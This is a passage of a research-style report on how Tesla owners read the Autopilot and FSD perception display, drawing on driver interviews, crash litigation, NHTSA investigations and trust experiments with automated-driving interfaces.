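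None of the 35 numbered questions in the main part of the interview mentioned the display. They covered topics such as trust, the position of hands and eyes, and reasons for taking over. Drivers who talked about the display therefore probably raised it themselves. This makes their remarks more telling, but the interviews don't show how many of the other drivers would have agreed.

The other main source is *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. All had used FSD for at least six months, and 15 reported using it at least 90 per cent of the time. The researchers counted "monitoring the interface" as part of the work of supervising the car, but none of the remarks they quote mentions the visualization.

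### A drawn object

R087 says most clearly that seeing objects on the screen is reassuring: "I feel safer because I see the perception on the screen." According to this driver, the picture gives the confidence of "knowing exactly what it is seeing compared to blindly believing". "Exactly" is too strong, since the display in 2022 left out general obstacles that the car could detect. R087 also judges the safety of the drive by what the car detects, without mentioning how the car will respond.

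The display made R087 feel safer, but this driver seems to have relied on the car's speed rather than the picture when deciding whether to intervene. Suryana and colleagues quote R087 as saying that if the car isn't slowing down soon enough for a stop sign, R087 brakes, which switches the system off. Two remarks from one interview can't show that the picture never influenced R087's decisions, but they suggest that a driver can find the display comforting and still watch what the car is doing.

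Nordhoff and Hagenzieker report that the display gave drivers information about the car's intentions and reasoning, and that participants found it visually demanding and a distraction from driving.

Their word counts are almost no use for judging how often drivers talked about the display. A program searched the transcripts for words connected with each theme that appeared near words about trust or safety. "Transparency", the theme that includes R087's remark, produced only 9 of 1,196 matches for trust and 18 of 3,300 for perceived safety. But the program's search words for this theme were "visibility", "understandable", "transparency" and "transparent". It did not search for "screen", "display" or "visualization", and R087's remark contains none of the words it did search for.

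### A missing object

One driver, R011, took an empty patch on the display as evidence that the car would have hit an object in the road. During the interview, R011 played a YouTube video of the drive, on which R011's fiancé had spotted the object and R011 had taken over. R011 pointed out that the display showed nothing there and said, "So, I would have hit that if I didn't take over." That may be right, but the video can't confirm it, because R011 intervened before the car had a chance to respond.

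R096 described stopping for a passing train at a rural railway crossing that had a stop sign but no gates, lights or bells, and then turning on FSD Beta. The screen showed the train as a line of semi-trucks. Then the trucks disappeared from the screen, and the car began to accelerate normally towards the moving train before R096 braked.

This is the strongest case in the interviews of a change in the visualization coming before a dangerous mistake. R096 reported braking "as soon as it started to accelerate", so the car's movement prompted the intervention, not the empty screen, though an owner who hears the story might reasonably decide to brake whenever a large object vanishes from the display. The account rests on one driver's memory of a few seconds.

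One widely reported interpretation of icons missing from the display came from Heather Knight, a robotics researcher who was trying the car and did not own it. Fortune (2017) covered her review, "Tesla Autopilot Review: Bikers will die", which followed a drive around southern California with a colleague from Stanford. She estimated that Autopilot had classified about 30 per cent of other cars and 1 per cent of bicyclists. According to road.cc's *Never use Tesla Autopilot feature around cyclists, warns robotics expert*, she still gave the display an A+ because it helped drivers understand how poor the car's perception was.

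Knight added that a Tesla might detect something without classifying it. Webber (2017), in *Can autonomous vehicles co-exist with bicyclists and pedestrians?*, soon repeated her estimate in a simpler form, writing that the display "only recognized one percent of bicycles". This wording made a driver's impression sound more like a measurement.

Electrek objected that Knight had based the figures purely on what the instrument cluster displayed. The criticism is fair, because the icons Tesla announced in early 2016 were for cars, trucks and motorcycles, and the display may still have had no bicycle icon in 2017. If so, the 1 per cent figure mostly reflects which icons were available. Knight's cautious advice never to use Autopilot around bicyclists was sensible either way.

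Drivers can also use the display to check the car's route against the road. In another video, R011 showed the researcher a turn into a strip mall where the lane markings were unusual. The display showed the car turning right "into nothing", where there was no car park, and R011 took over to reach the real entrance. Checking the route this way requires fewer assumptions than guessing from a missing icon what the car has failed to detect.

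### "The car saw everything"

Drivers often say that the car "saw" or "didn't see" something. In most of the quoted remarks, they inferred this from the car's behaviour rather than from what was on the screen. The table gives the basis for seven of these remarks, as far as it is clear from the quotations.

| Remark | Driver and source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The car "saw everything" in a severe storm | P11, Mukherjee and colleagues | The car "drove perfectly" |
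| The car "didn't see the other cars coming in" | P6, Mukherjee and colleagues | The driver had to steer during a merge |
| The car "didn't see" a block of Styrofoam | R048, Nordhoff and colleagues | The car ran over it |
| "You can't see these two lines of cars coming at you?" | R052, Nordhoff and De Winter | The car seemed about to turn left across traffic |
| Autopilot "saw" a car veering over from the next lane | R091, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker | A flashing red warning and an evasive movement |
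| "I saw that it sees the car" | R087, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker | Unclear: the steering wheel resisted a lane change, but R087 may also have looked at the screen |
| A cyclist passed whom the driver missed, "but the car did" see | P5, Mukherjee and colleagues | Not stated |

Of the 2024 interviewees, P5 is the most likely to have been talking about the display. A car does not necessarily have to brake or swerve for a cyclist who rides past quickly, so an icon may have been the only sign that the car had detected the cyclist. But P5 could also have inferred this from a small change in speed.

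P11's remark is not evidence about the screen. This driver could "barely see out the front windshield" and might naturally have looked at the drawing, but in the quotation P11 cites only the car's good driving as proof that it sees well. Someone could reach the same belief in this way with the screen off.

R048's remark has the reverse problem. This driver was talking to a passenger and looked up to find the Styrofoam directly ahead. The car hit it. The car may have failed to detect the block, or it may have detected the block and failed to avoid it. The driver mentions nothing about the screen that might show which happened.

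### Flicker and doubt

The interviews offer little support for the idea that owners read flicker as a sign that the car is unsure, since none of the quoted drivers describes a flickering icon that way. Drivers do often say the car seems unsure, but they infer this from how it moves. R008 called it "hesitant" when it slowed down and seemed not to know what to do. R058 described waiting for a left turn while the car crept forward and appeared to be "still kind of thinking" after a gap had opened.

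Nordhoff and Hagenzieker made confidence one of their themes because drivers took assertive driving as a sign that the system knew what it was doing, and cautious driving as a sign that it didn't. One driver, R071, said that the "lack of confidence" in FSD Beta's manoeuvres alone felt unsafe.

Commentators such as Drive Tesla Canada and Missy Cummings have been more willing to judge the car's perception by what the display shows. Owners may do the same without mentioning it to an interviewer, because a twitching steering wheel is harder to ignore than a twitching icon and much more likely to come to mind when someone asks about feeling unsafe.

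### A better picture after an update

R043 is the clearest example of a driver whose trust rose with the quality of the picture. "I would trust version 10 more than version 9", this driver explained, "just because it shows so much more on the screen". The driver cited how much the picture contained, not how steady it was, but the remark still shows that a change to the display could raise a driver's trust without any mention of better driving.

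R043 was more careful in practice after an update, and describes in Nordhoff and De Winter trying each new version on the same stretches of road. If it did "something really bad" a few times on one of them, R043 stopped using FSD Beta there until the next version. Once, the car took a motorway exit that it should have passed, and R043 did not use the system again for the rest of the 30-minute drive. The display affected how much R043 reported trusting the system, but R043 decided whether to rely on it based on the car's mistakes.

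P9, one of the drivers in the 2024 interviews, also had to "restart each trust again" after updates by learning what the new software could and couldn't do. The process P9 describes involves watching how the system behaves, and P9 doesn't mention how it looks.

Some owners have judged the display separately from the car's driving. When FSD Beta 9 improved the display, for example, early testers mostly praised the display and not the driving.

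Updates also change more than the picture. R037 said reading a long list of improvements in the release notes had "a high impact" on how safe the system seemed. An owner who installs a new version may read the notes, admire the new graphics and enjoy a good first drive on the same day. If that owner then trusts the car more, an interview can't reliably separate the effects of the three.

### The car that sees more than the driver

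Several drivers believed the car noticed things before they did. P13 said it sometimes began to slow down for pedestrians P13 had not yet noticed. R093 turned a corner in the dark, and a man walked out in front of the car. "I would have hit him," R093 said. R074 credited Autopilot with judgement as well, saying it would move into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. This happened so often that R074 thought it "can't be coincidence".

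These experiences are good reasons to value the car's detection as a supplement to the driver's own, but they give a one-sided record. If the car detects a pedestrian the driver missed, the driver finds out because it brakes or draws a figure on the screen. The driver usually never learns about a pedestrian they both missed, since most such encounters end without a collision. An owner can therefore see many examples of the car outperforming them while learning little about what it fails to detect.

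Believing that the car sees more also makes its mistakes harder to recognise. R071 described FSD Beta making "unnecessary wiggles" in its lane. Each one caused anxiety, because "you think there's something I didn't see", such as a cat running into the road. R071 also worried about overcorrecting and swerving into another car. R096's car once swerved so strongly that it pulled the driver's arm off the armrest. R096 later checked the car's camera recording for a person or an animal and found nothing.

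Phantom icons pose the same problem. A driver who trusts the car's cameras more than their own eyes may search the pavement for a pedestrian who appears only on the screen. The error is obvious in an empty cemetery, but on a dark street with parked cars, the driver may need a second or two to decide that nobody is there, and will spend that time looking away from the road ahead.

### Drivers who want more than the picture

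Some drivers could see the car's surroundings drawn on the display but still felt that they could not tell what the car was doing. R053 said that the car sometimes felt like "an opaque black box" and that understanding the reasons for its decisions would make the drive feel safer. R040 wanted to see the car's decisions, with an explanation such as "object avoidance".

None of the interviewees quoted in these papers says outright that the picture and the driving are separate. That view appears more clearly in public arguments about particular faults, such as Electrek's reply to Knight, or Teslascope's assurance that the out-of-sync graphics of 2022 did not affect the driving.

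R011 worked out what the cameras could see from the car's position instead of relying on the display. When FSD Beta tried to turn right at a red light, the driver stopped it because a truck blocked the view: "There's no way that it knows it has the right of way." Any driver can make the same check through the windscreen, and its result does not change when Tesla redesigns the display.

R003 was more generally sceptical, saying "I would never trust software completely" because software always has problems. Such a driver might find the visualization interesting without treating it as a reason to relax.

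### What videos can add

Video can show what drivers did at the time, while interviews depend on what they remember and choose to mention. Brown and Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) used publicly available videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers make sense of the cars' actions. Brown turned to YouTube because the companies released so little data, according to Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*.

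The 2017 study focuses on how people communicate through the movement of cars and how they interpret it. It also suggests ways to make an autopilot's actions clearer to its driver and to others on the road. Its main evidence, like most of the interview remarks, concerns what cars do.

The same method could show whether a driver looked at the display before reacting or only afterwards, which interviews can't reliably establish. Suppose an icon disappears at 10.0 seconds, the driver glances at the screen at 10.4, the car accelerates at 11.0 and the driver brakes at 11.5. The missing icon could have prepared the driver to brake. If the glance comes at 12.0 seconds instead, the driver can only have used the screen to explain the event afterwards. A recording would have to show the road, the screen and the driver's eyes together to distinguish these cases. Many owners' videos show the road and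 the screen but not the eyes.

### Whose readings these are

The drivers in these studies are not typical of Tesla owners. In the 2022 interviews, 91 per cent were men, 30 per cent were engineers and 60 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers found them through Tesla forums and social media. Nordhoff and colleagues point out that the drivers had selected themselves three times, by buying the car, entering the FSD Beta programme and volunteering for the study. Tesla had also chosen the early testers, who included presidents of owners' clubs, YouTubers and drivers with high safety scores.

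The sample contains many engineers and many enthusiasts, and it is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Engineers may read the screen more carefully because they know that software can detect an object and still handle it badly, while enthusiasts may be more willing to believe that the car detects everything.

Mukherjee and colleagues recruited six of their 17 drivers through Reddit, Facebook and X, and found others through direct contact and personal referrals. Ten of the 17 listed YouTube as a source of information about FSD, so the interviews and owners' videos are not independent evidence. A driver who tells a researcher that the car hasn't detected an object if the screen doesn't show it may have got the idea from a video.

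The papers are also a poor guide to how common each reading is. In the 2022 project, one researcher sorted the remarks into themes, each of which needed mentions from at least five drivers, and the published quotations are examples chosen from much longer transcripts. R087 and R043 show that owners can draw these inferences, but the share of owners who do is unknown. Both sets of interviews took place before Reality View, so they don't cover how owners read a generated street.

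Test drives add another distortion. Nine of the 103 drivers said they changed their routes because of FSD Beta. R085 used an app to pick at random from a list of a couple of hundred local addresses, to find situations the car handled badly. Someone who does this for fun sees more faults than a commuter does, and probably watches the screen more closely.

The videos that become popular are even less representative. Suppose the display leaves out a visible pedestrian on 1,000 drives, and the driver has to intervene on 10 of them. If owners post five videos of drives with an intervention and five of drives without one, half of the videos will show the car failing, although the true share is 1 per cent. The uneventful videos will also attract fewer viewers, so most people who come across the subject will see only the failures.

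Drivers' own experience is also incomplete, because once they take over, they can't see what the car would have done. When traffic ahead slows quickly, R070 brakes without waiting for the car 80 per cent of the time, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". R012 would not wait to find out whether the car could turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, because a failure would mean an accident. Both are right to intervene. But a driver who brakes each time a pedestrian is missing from the screen will never learn how often the car would have stopped by itself, and every safe outcome will seem to confirm that the missing pedestrian was a warning.

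## What a drawn or missing object says about the car's next action

Owners who use the display to predict the car's behaviour expect the car to deal with anything that appears on the screen and to fail with anything that doesn't. Testing these expectations requires knowing whether the screen showed each object and whether the car handled it, meaning that the car slowed, stopped or steered adequately without the driver's help. The table gives one case for each combination.

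| | The car handled it | The car did not handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | A red light in 2020, with Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control on | A red light in late 2019, when Tesla's preview drew it but Autopilot would not stop for it |
| Not drawn | Speed bumps in early versions of FSD Beta | The train that vanished from driver R096's screen before the car accelerated towards it |

Both rules have exceptions. The two red lights looked much the same on screen, but the car would stop for only one of them. The train fits the second rule, though only R096's account supports it.

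Cristovao wrote that cars had reacted to speed bumps for several beta versions before the display began to draw them. An object's absence can be informative only if the display normally draws objects of that type, so drivers could infer nothing from a missing bump in those versions. Cristovao also noted that the drawing isn't "tied one-to-one" to what the car detects and uses, although Tesla keeps the two close so that drivers understand what the car can detect.

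A Tesla draws and handles most of the traffic it passes, so the rule that it will handle whatever it draws seems to work on almost every drive. The rule would seem to work just as well if the drawing had no influence on the driving.

### What the manual tells drivers

Tesla accepts neither rule in its owner's manual. It says the visualization "may not be a holistic representation", which applies to missing objects. For drawn objects, Tesla says only that highlighted ones are priorities that FSD is "actively controlling for". It doesn't promise that the response will be good enough, and warns in the same chapter that FSD may in rare cases fail to slow or stop for a sign or traffic light. In its US manual, Tesla lists debris, open doors and cargo sticking out of vehicles among the situations where the driver may need to intervene.

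The chapter also says that if the driver presses the accelerator while FSD is on, the "system may not brake for obstacles". This applies even to obstacles that the screen shows clearly.

Tesla writes that the "absence of a warning" from the system that monitors the driver's attention "does not mean it is safe" to stop paying attention to the driving. The chapter on FSD has no instruction for a driver who notices an object missing from the drawing. The general instruction is to watch the road and be ready to act, which would make the drawing irrelevant to the driver's decision.

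Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* warns drivers that the features may not work as intended in poor visibility or when direct sunlight interferes with a camera. Musk was less careful when he replied publicly to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and sun, writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes this reply in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and asks whether it is accurate.

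### Detected but not avoided: *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, produced an unusually detailed public comparison between what a Tesla detected and what it did. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S towards a T-junction with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph (100 km/h). He then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

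According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and never applied the emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had warned the driver, McGee, that the cruise control would not brake. The only later alert in the court's account was a visual one 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off.

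These detections come from the car's data and don't establish what was on McGee's screen. Tesla did not begin to draw stop signs for owners until December 2019, so the car had detected this one without showing it. The display could already draw vehicles, and the Tahoe may well have appeared. If it did, the car displayed the Tahoe but did not avoid it. McGee was looking at the floor, so the crash is not evidence of how a driver would have interpreted the display.

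The court case also produced a video that people could easily mistake for the driver's view. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla denied having the key data until a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The hacker used the data to make an annotated video. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* says the video shows the pedestrians at precise distances, and PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* adds that it shows the system plotting a path straight through the truck.

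If the reconstruction is right, the planned path was a much better sign of danger than the detected truck. A line running through the truck icon would have given the driver a clear reason to brake, while the icon alone might have been reassuring.

The crash shows that detection does not guarantee a response, but it is weaker evidence of how often Autopilot failed to respond to objects it had detected. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and the two sides disputed whether that had disabled the automatic braking. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. The software is also more than seven years old.

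McGee reportedly expected that if Autopilot encountered a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". McGee didn't mention the screen in that remark, but made the same assumption that a car that detects an object will avoid it. McGee also accepted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. The final alert came 1.65 seconds, or about 46 metres, before impact. A driver who took one second to react and then braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would still have hit the Tahoe at about 49 mph.

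In August 2025, a jury held Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

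The accelerator has come up again in a more recent fatal crash. In a comment on Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), Nkozi Knight argues that the driver's actions matter more in this crash because, according to the reported data, the driver pressed the accelerator fully and reached 73 mph on a residential street. Knight still wants Tesla to say whether the car detected the end of the drivable space.

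### Not detected: crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns the opposite problem. When the agency closed the first stage in March 2026, it described additional crashes it had found in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

Cases like these make the second rule plausible. If the software never detected the vehicle ahead, it could neither draw it nor brake for it. But NHTSA's summary describes the system's detections and alerts, not what the screen showed. A vehicle that the software lost at the last moment could have been on the display until then.

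In a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to recreate what the in-car screen would have shown immediately before and during each crash. It asked separately for the vehicle logs, the camera video with and without annotations, and renderings of the planned path. With all of these, investigators could check whether the car detected an object, drew it and included it in its plan. Tesla's answer was due by 12 August.

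Recreations of crashes can show how often an object was missing from the display when the car failed. To know whether a missing object is a useful warning, investigators would also need a sample of ordinary drives showing how often objects are missing when the car responds correctly.

The drivers in these crashes seem to have had little warning of any kind. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise the conditions or alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has updated the software meant to detect poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes on NHTSA's list.

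When it works, an explicit alert is a much clearer sign than a missing icon. One FSD user, Maltin, told Rolling Stone that when the sun is low, the car will sometimes "just put a big red warning on the screen" asking the driver to take over, Futurism reported. However, NHTSA's letter asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A driver who is watching the road as instructed could easily miss a silent yellow message.

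### Where the investigations stand

The visibility investigation has reached a stage that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. When it opened this stage, NHTSA (2026) estimated that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, so the investigation is partly about what drivers learn from the car.

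In May 2026, Reuters counted four active NHTSA investigations into FSD and Autopilot. One examines whether a 2023 recall did enough to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. NHTSA opened another in October 2025, which covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Some owners complained that FSD misread traffic lights, and others that it failed to stop completely at red ones.

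A driver might be able to spot a misread light, because the screen could show green while the real light is red. If the car has read the red light correctly but is going to drive through it anyway, the drawn light will match the real one. The driver would have to look at the planned path or notice that the car isn't slowing down to catch this.

Reuters also interviewed former Tesla workers who had labelled video to train FSD. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Three described cars hitting animals at speed without braking. Reuters did not see the clips, and a car that didn't brake may still have detected the animal. The accounts show that FSD mishandled some objects, but not whether those objects appeared on the screen.

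Public crash reports are unlikely to settle whether a drawn or missing object indicates what the car will do next, because the federal records are partly redacted. Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from those records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026).

### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking is sudden braking with no apparent cause. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD AI Systems Under Scrutiny After Phantom Braking* reports that complaints about it rose sharply in early 2022 and that US senators and regulators took an interest. The entry attributes the problem to Tesla's decision to stop using radar, but it is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the cause.

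If an icon appears on an empty road and the car brakes, the driver can see a likely reason and reject it. Braking with nothing on the screen is harder to interpret, because the screen looks the same whether the car made a mistake, detected something the display leaves out (such as debris), or detected something the driver missed.

A driver who takes the empty screen as proof that the car slowed by mistake may press the accelerator to keep the traffic behind from getting too close. But pressing it can stop the car from braking for obstacles, so the driver needs to check the road first.

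The simplest way to reduce phantom braking is to require stronger evidence of a hazard before the car brakes, which also makes it more likely to miss a real one. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on the number of real hazards missed. Fewer false alarms would make the car feel more competent to an owner even if it had become slightly worse at stopping for real obstacles.

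### How much a missing object should worry a driver

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a driver can learn from the screen. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a car fails to handle 1 in 10,000 of the objects that matter to its driving. The display omits 50 per cent of the objects that the car fails with, and 1 per cent of those it handles. The chance of failure when an object is missing is then:

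(0.5 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

The same calculation is easier to follow as counts for a million objects.

| On the screen | Car fails | Car copes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 50 | 9,999 | About 0.5% |
| Drawn | 50 | 989,901 | About 0.005% |
| All objects | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

The car is about 50 times as likely as average to fail to handle an object that is missing from the screen, but it still handles about 200 missing objects for each failure. The risk is only halved when an object is drawn, because half of the failures involve objects that are on the screen.

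If the picture is only loosely connected to the driving, the display might omit just 2 of the 100 objects that the car fails with and draw the other 98. The chance of failure is then about 0.02 per cent for a missing object and 0.0099 per cent for a drawn one, compared with 0.01 per cent overall. The display looks the same to the driver as before and omits nearly as many objects, but it is much less useful as a warning.

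Nobody outside Tesla knows which account is closer to the truth. End-to-end driving probably weakened the connection between the display and the car's driving from v12 onwards, and the encoder that Reality View shares with the driving model may have strengthened it again. The answer may also vary by type of object, as it did with speed bumps.

Driving conditions affect the chance of failure at least as much as whether the display draws an object. Suppose that in low sun the car fails with 1 object in 100, and that the display omits the same proportions of objects as in the first example. A missing object then means a 34 per cent chance of failure. A drawn one still means 0.5 per cent, the same as a missing object in good light. If glare also made the display omit 10 per cent of the objects that the car handles, the chance of failure for a missing object would fall to about 5 per cent, while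 the chance for a drawn one would barely change. A driver facing low sun therefore has good reason to be ready to brake whatever the screen shows.

### What a driver can do with each sign

A plain icon is evidence that the car has detected an object, while highlighting also suggests that the car is responding to it. A planned path that stops short of the object is better evidence of a response because it shows the car's planned movement, though the plan can change or fail.

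Some signs on the display call for the driver to act at once. According to Cristovao, a vehicle on the FSD Beta display turned red when the car calculated that it was closing in too fast, and a pedestrian could flash red for the same reason. A path drawn through an object is equally urgent. McGee's car gave no warning, so a driver may need to brake even when none of these signs appears.

A missing object can justify moving a foot to the brake. In the first example, the driver would do this about 200 times for each real failure, but it has almost no downside. Braking hard each time, however, could surprise the driver behind, and the car's behaviour and the road ahead are better guides to whether hard braking is necessary.

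Seeing an object on the screen does not justify looking away from the road, even though the risk from any one drawn object is tiny. An owner who passes 200 relevant objects a day would pass a million in just under 14 years. At the rates in the first example, the car would mishandle about seven objects a year, and three or four of them would be on the screen at the time. An owner who looked up only when something was missing from the screen would be unprepared for those three or four.

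That owner would also have to watch the road to notice that the display had left out the man between the vans, and seeing him is already a reason to be ready to brake.

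## What experiments and driver studies have measured

In early December 2026, one general web search and two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no study that tested whether Tesla's real display helps drivers rely on the car at the right moments. Such a study would have to change what the display shows, or compare drivers who use it with drivers who don't, and record when each group takes over. The searches did not cover news archives or PubMed, an index of medical and psychological research, and Tesla may have run unpublished tests.

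*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says that FSD's screen builds trust by showing the car's next action before it happens. This is plausible, but more trust is an improvement only where the car drives well enough to justify it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with similar displays. Most of these experiments asked people to watch a drive and then rate it.

### Pictures that raise trust

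*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, a study by Häuslschmid and colleagues, compared three displays laid over a driving scene: a cartoon chauffeur, a miniature world showing how the car interpreted its surroundings, and plain indicators. The miniature world raised trust the most, while the chauffeur did not differ significantly from the indicators. The miniature world was based on Tesla's visualization, according to *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023). A display like Tesla's can therefore raise trust, at least among people judging a car they aren't responsible for.

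In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021), 32 people watched five videos, each about 50 seconds long, of the same city drive in a simulated Tesla Model X. One video had no display. In two, a tablet in the centre of the dashboard showed objects coloured by type. The other two used augmented reality to place the colours over the objects themselves, as if on the windscreen. One version of each display showed only road users, and the other added signposts.

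Average trust was 4.29 without a display, 4.59 and 4.65 with the two tablet versions, and 5.17 with the fuller windscreen version. The tablet, the nearest equivalent to Tesla's screen, scored significantly lower than the fuller windscreen version and not significantly higher than no display. Using the tablet also took more mental effort than using the windscreen versions. Participants had to match each object on the tablet to the same object on the road, as Tesla drivers do.

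Participants also thought the car detected objects better when they saw the fuller windscreen display than when they saw no display. The car drove identically in all five videos, so the display alone changed their opinion of its detection. Their ratings of its steering and speed control did not change significantly. This fits the interviews with Tesla owners, in which driver R087 found the display reassuring but braked based on what the car did.

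The simulated display coloured every object correctly, and the participants had no driving to take over. One participant wrote, "I was able to understand what the car is seeing and what not", and said that without the display they had been "alert at every encounter". Relaxing would be good for a passenger in a car that needs no supervision, but the same comment would be a warning sign from a driver supervising FSD, who is supposed to be alert at every encounter.

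The 2023 paper tested displays of planned paths instead of detected objects. In its first online experiment, 280 people judged ways of showing uncertainty in a simulation, and colour worked best. In the second, 238 people watched a real drive with predictions and plans calculated by real software. Showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer. Both kinds of path also improved people's opinion of the car's steering and speed control.

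Colley and colleagues left out blurred lines because viewers might have taken the blur for a flaw in the display. Any carmaker that wants to show uncertainty faces the same problem. A blurred pedestrian may be the most accurate way to show an uncertain detection, but it can look like a faulty screen. Colour avoids this problem, although drivers would still have to learn what each colour meant.

### Displays that make mistakes

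For their second experiment in 2021, Colley and colleagues replaced the perfect simulation with a video of a real drive through the centre of Ulm, Germany. Real software had coloured the people, vehicles and signs in the video. The colours flickered when the software changed how it classified something, and the researchers left the flicker in to show the software's uncertainty. Forty-one people watched the drive with and without the colours, in random order.

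Participants rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the car) at 21.02 on average with the colours and 16.61 without them. Trust was almost the same, at 3.32 and 3.31. Colley and colleagues see such a display as a way to calibrate trust, because it shows the software's failures without simply making people more trusting.

One participant's experience supports that view: "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works." But on average, participants rated the car's object recognition higher with the flawed display than with no display. They may have learned which objects the software recognised, or may just have been impressed that it recognised so many.

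An unchanged average is also weak evidence that trust was well calibrated. If half of the participants had gained half a point of trust and the other half had lost as much, the average would have stayed the same, whether or not those changes made their trust more accurate. To check calibration, the researchers would have needed scenes of the car driving well and scenes of it driving badly. The software had coloured a recording, so its mistakes could not affect how the car drove.

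Another participant asked for as little flicker as possible. Tesla owners welcomed smoother graphics in 2024 for similar reasons, so a carmaker that follows its customers' preferences is likely to remove flicker, one of the few visible signs of uncertainty.

The clearest evidence about display errors comes from *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 232 people in the United States. They watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds in which dashboard text and a spoken message explained what the car was doing and why. Each person saw nine scenarios, each in three versions with identical driving. The analysis covers only scenarios in which the car drove correctly and lawfully.

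If the car was braking for a pedestrian, the accurate message said so. The second version correctly said that the car was braking but gave a cyclist as the reason. The third said that the car was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong. The first three rows of the table use a scale from 0 to 10, and the last gives the share of answers in which people chose to rely on the car instead of taking control.

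| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

In this experiment, giving the wrong reason for braking reduced the number of answers in the car's favour by about a third, even though people could see it braking correctly. This mistake resembles a wrong icon on Tesla's display. Wrong descriptions of the car's action lowered confidence in its driving by 0.45 points more when acting on them would have caused an accident.

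It is hard to say whether these people were wrong to lose confidence. They had seen the car handle the situation, so they had no need to take over. But if the same software had written the message and driven the car, the mistake in the message would have been a good reason to expect trouble later. With Tesla's display, the right response to a mistake depends on how closely the drawing is connected to the driving, which outsiders don't know.

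The experiment also made errors unusually easy to notice, because a voice read out the wrong message while the road was in view. A Tesla driver can notice a wrong icon only by comparing the screen with the road, and may never do so. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and many were students taking part for course credit. The experiment measured only what they said they would do.

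Kaufman and colleagues also found that people were less willing to rely on the car in scenarios that seemed more dangerous. But at a given level of perceived danger, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving seemed more difficult. This is a concern for FSD, which needs supervision, because a driver who leaves the hardest junctions to it may be relying on it most where it is most likely to fail.

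### When the display shows no vehicle ahead

None of these experiments isolated the effect of a missing object. *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) came closest. In this study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, with the instrument cluster of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz showing what its Level 2 system was doing. Some were trained on the display first.

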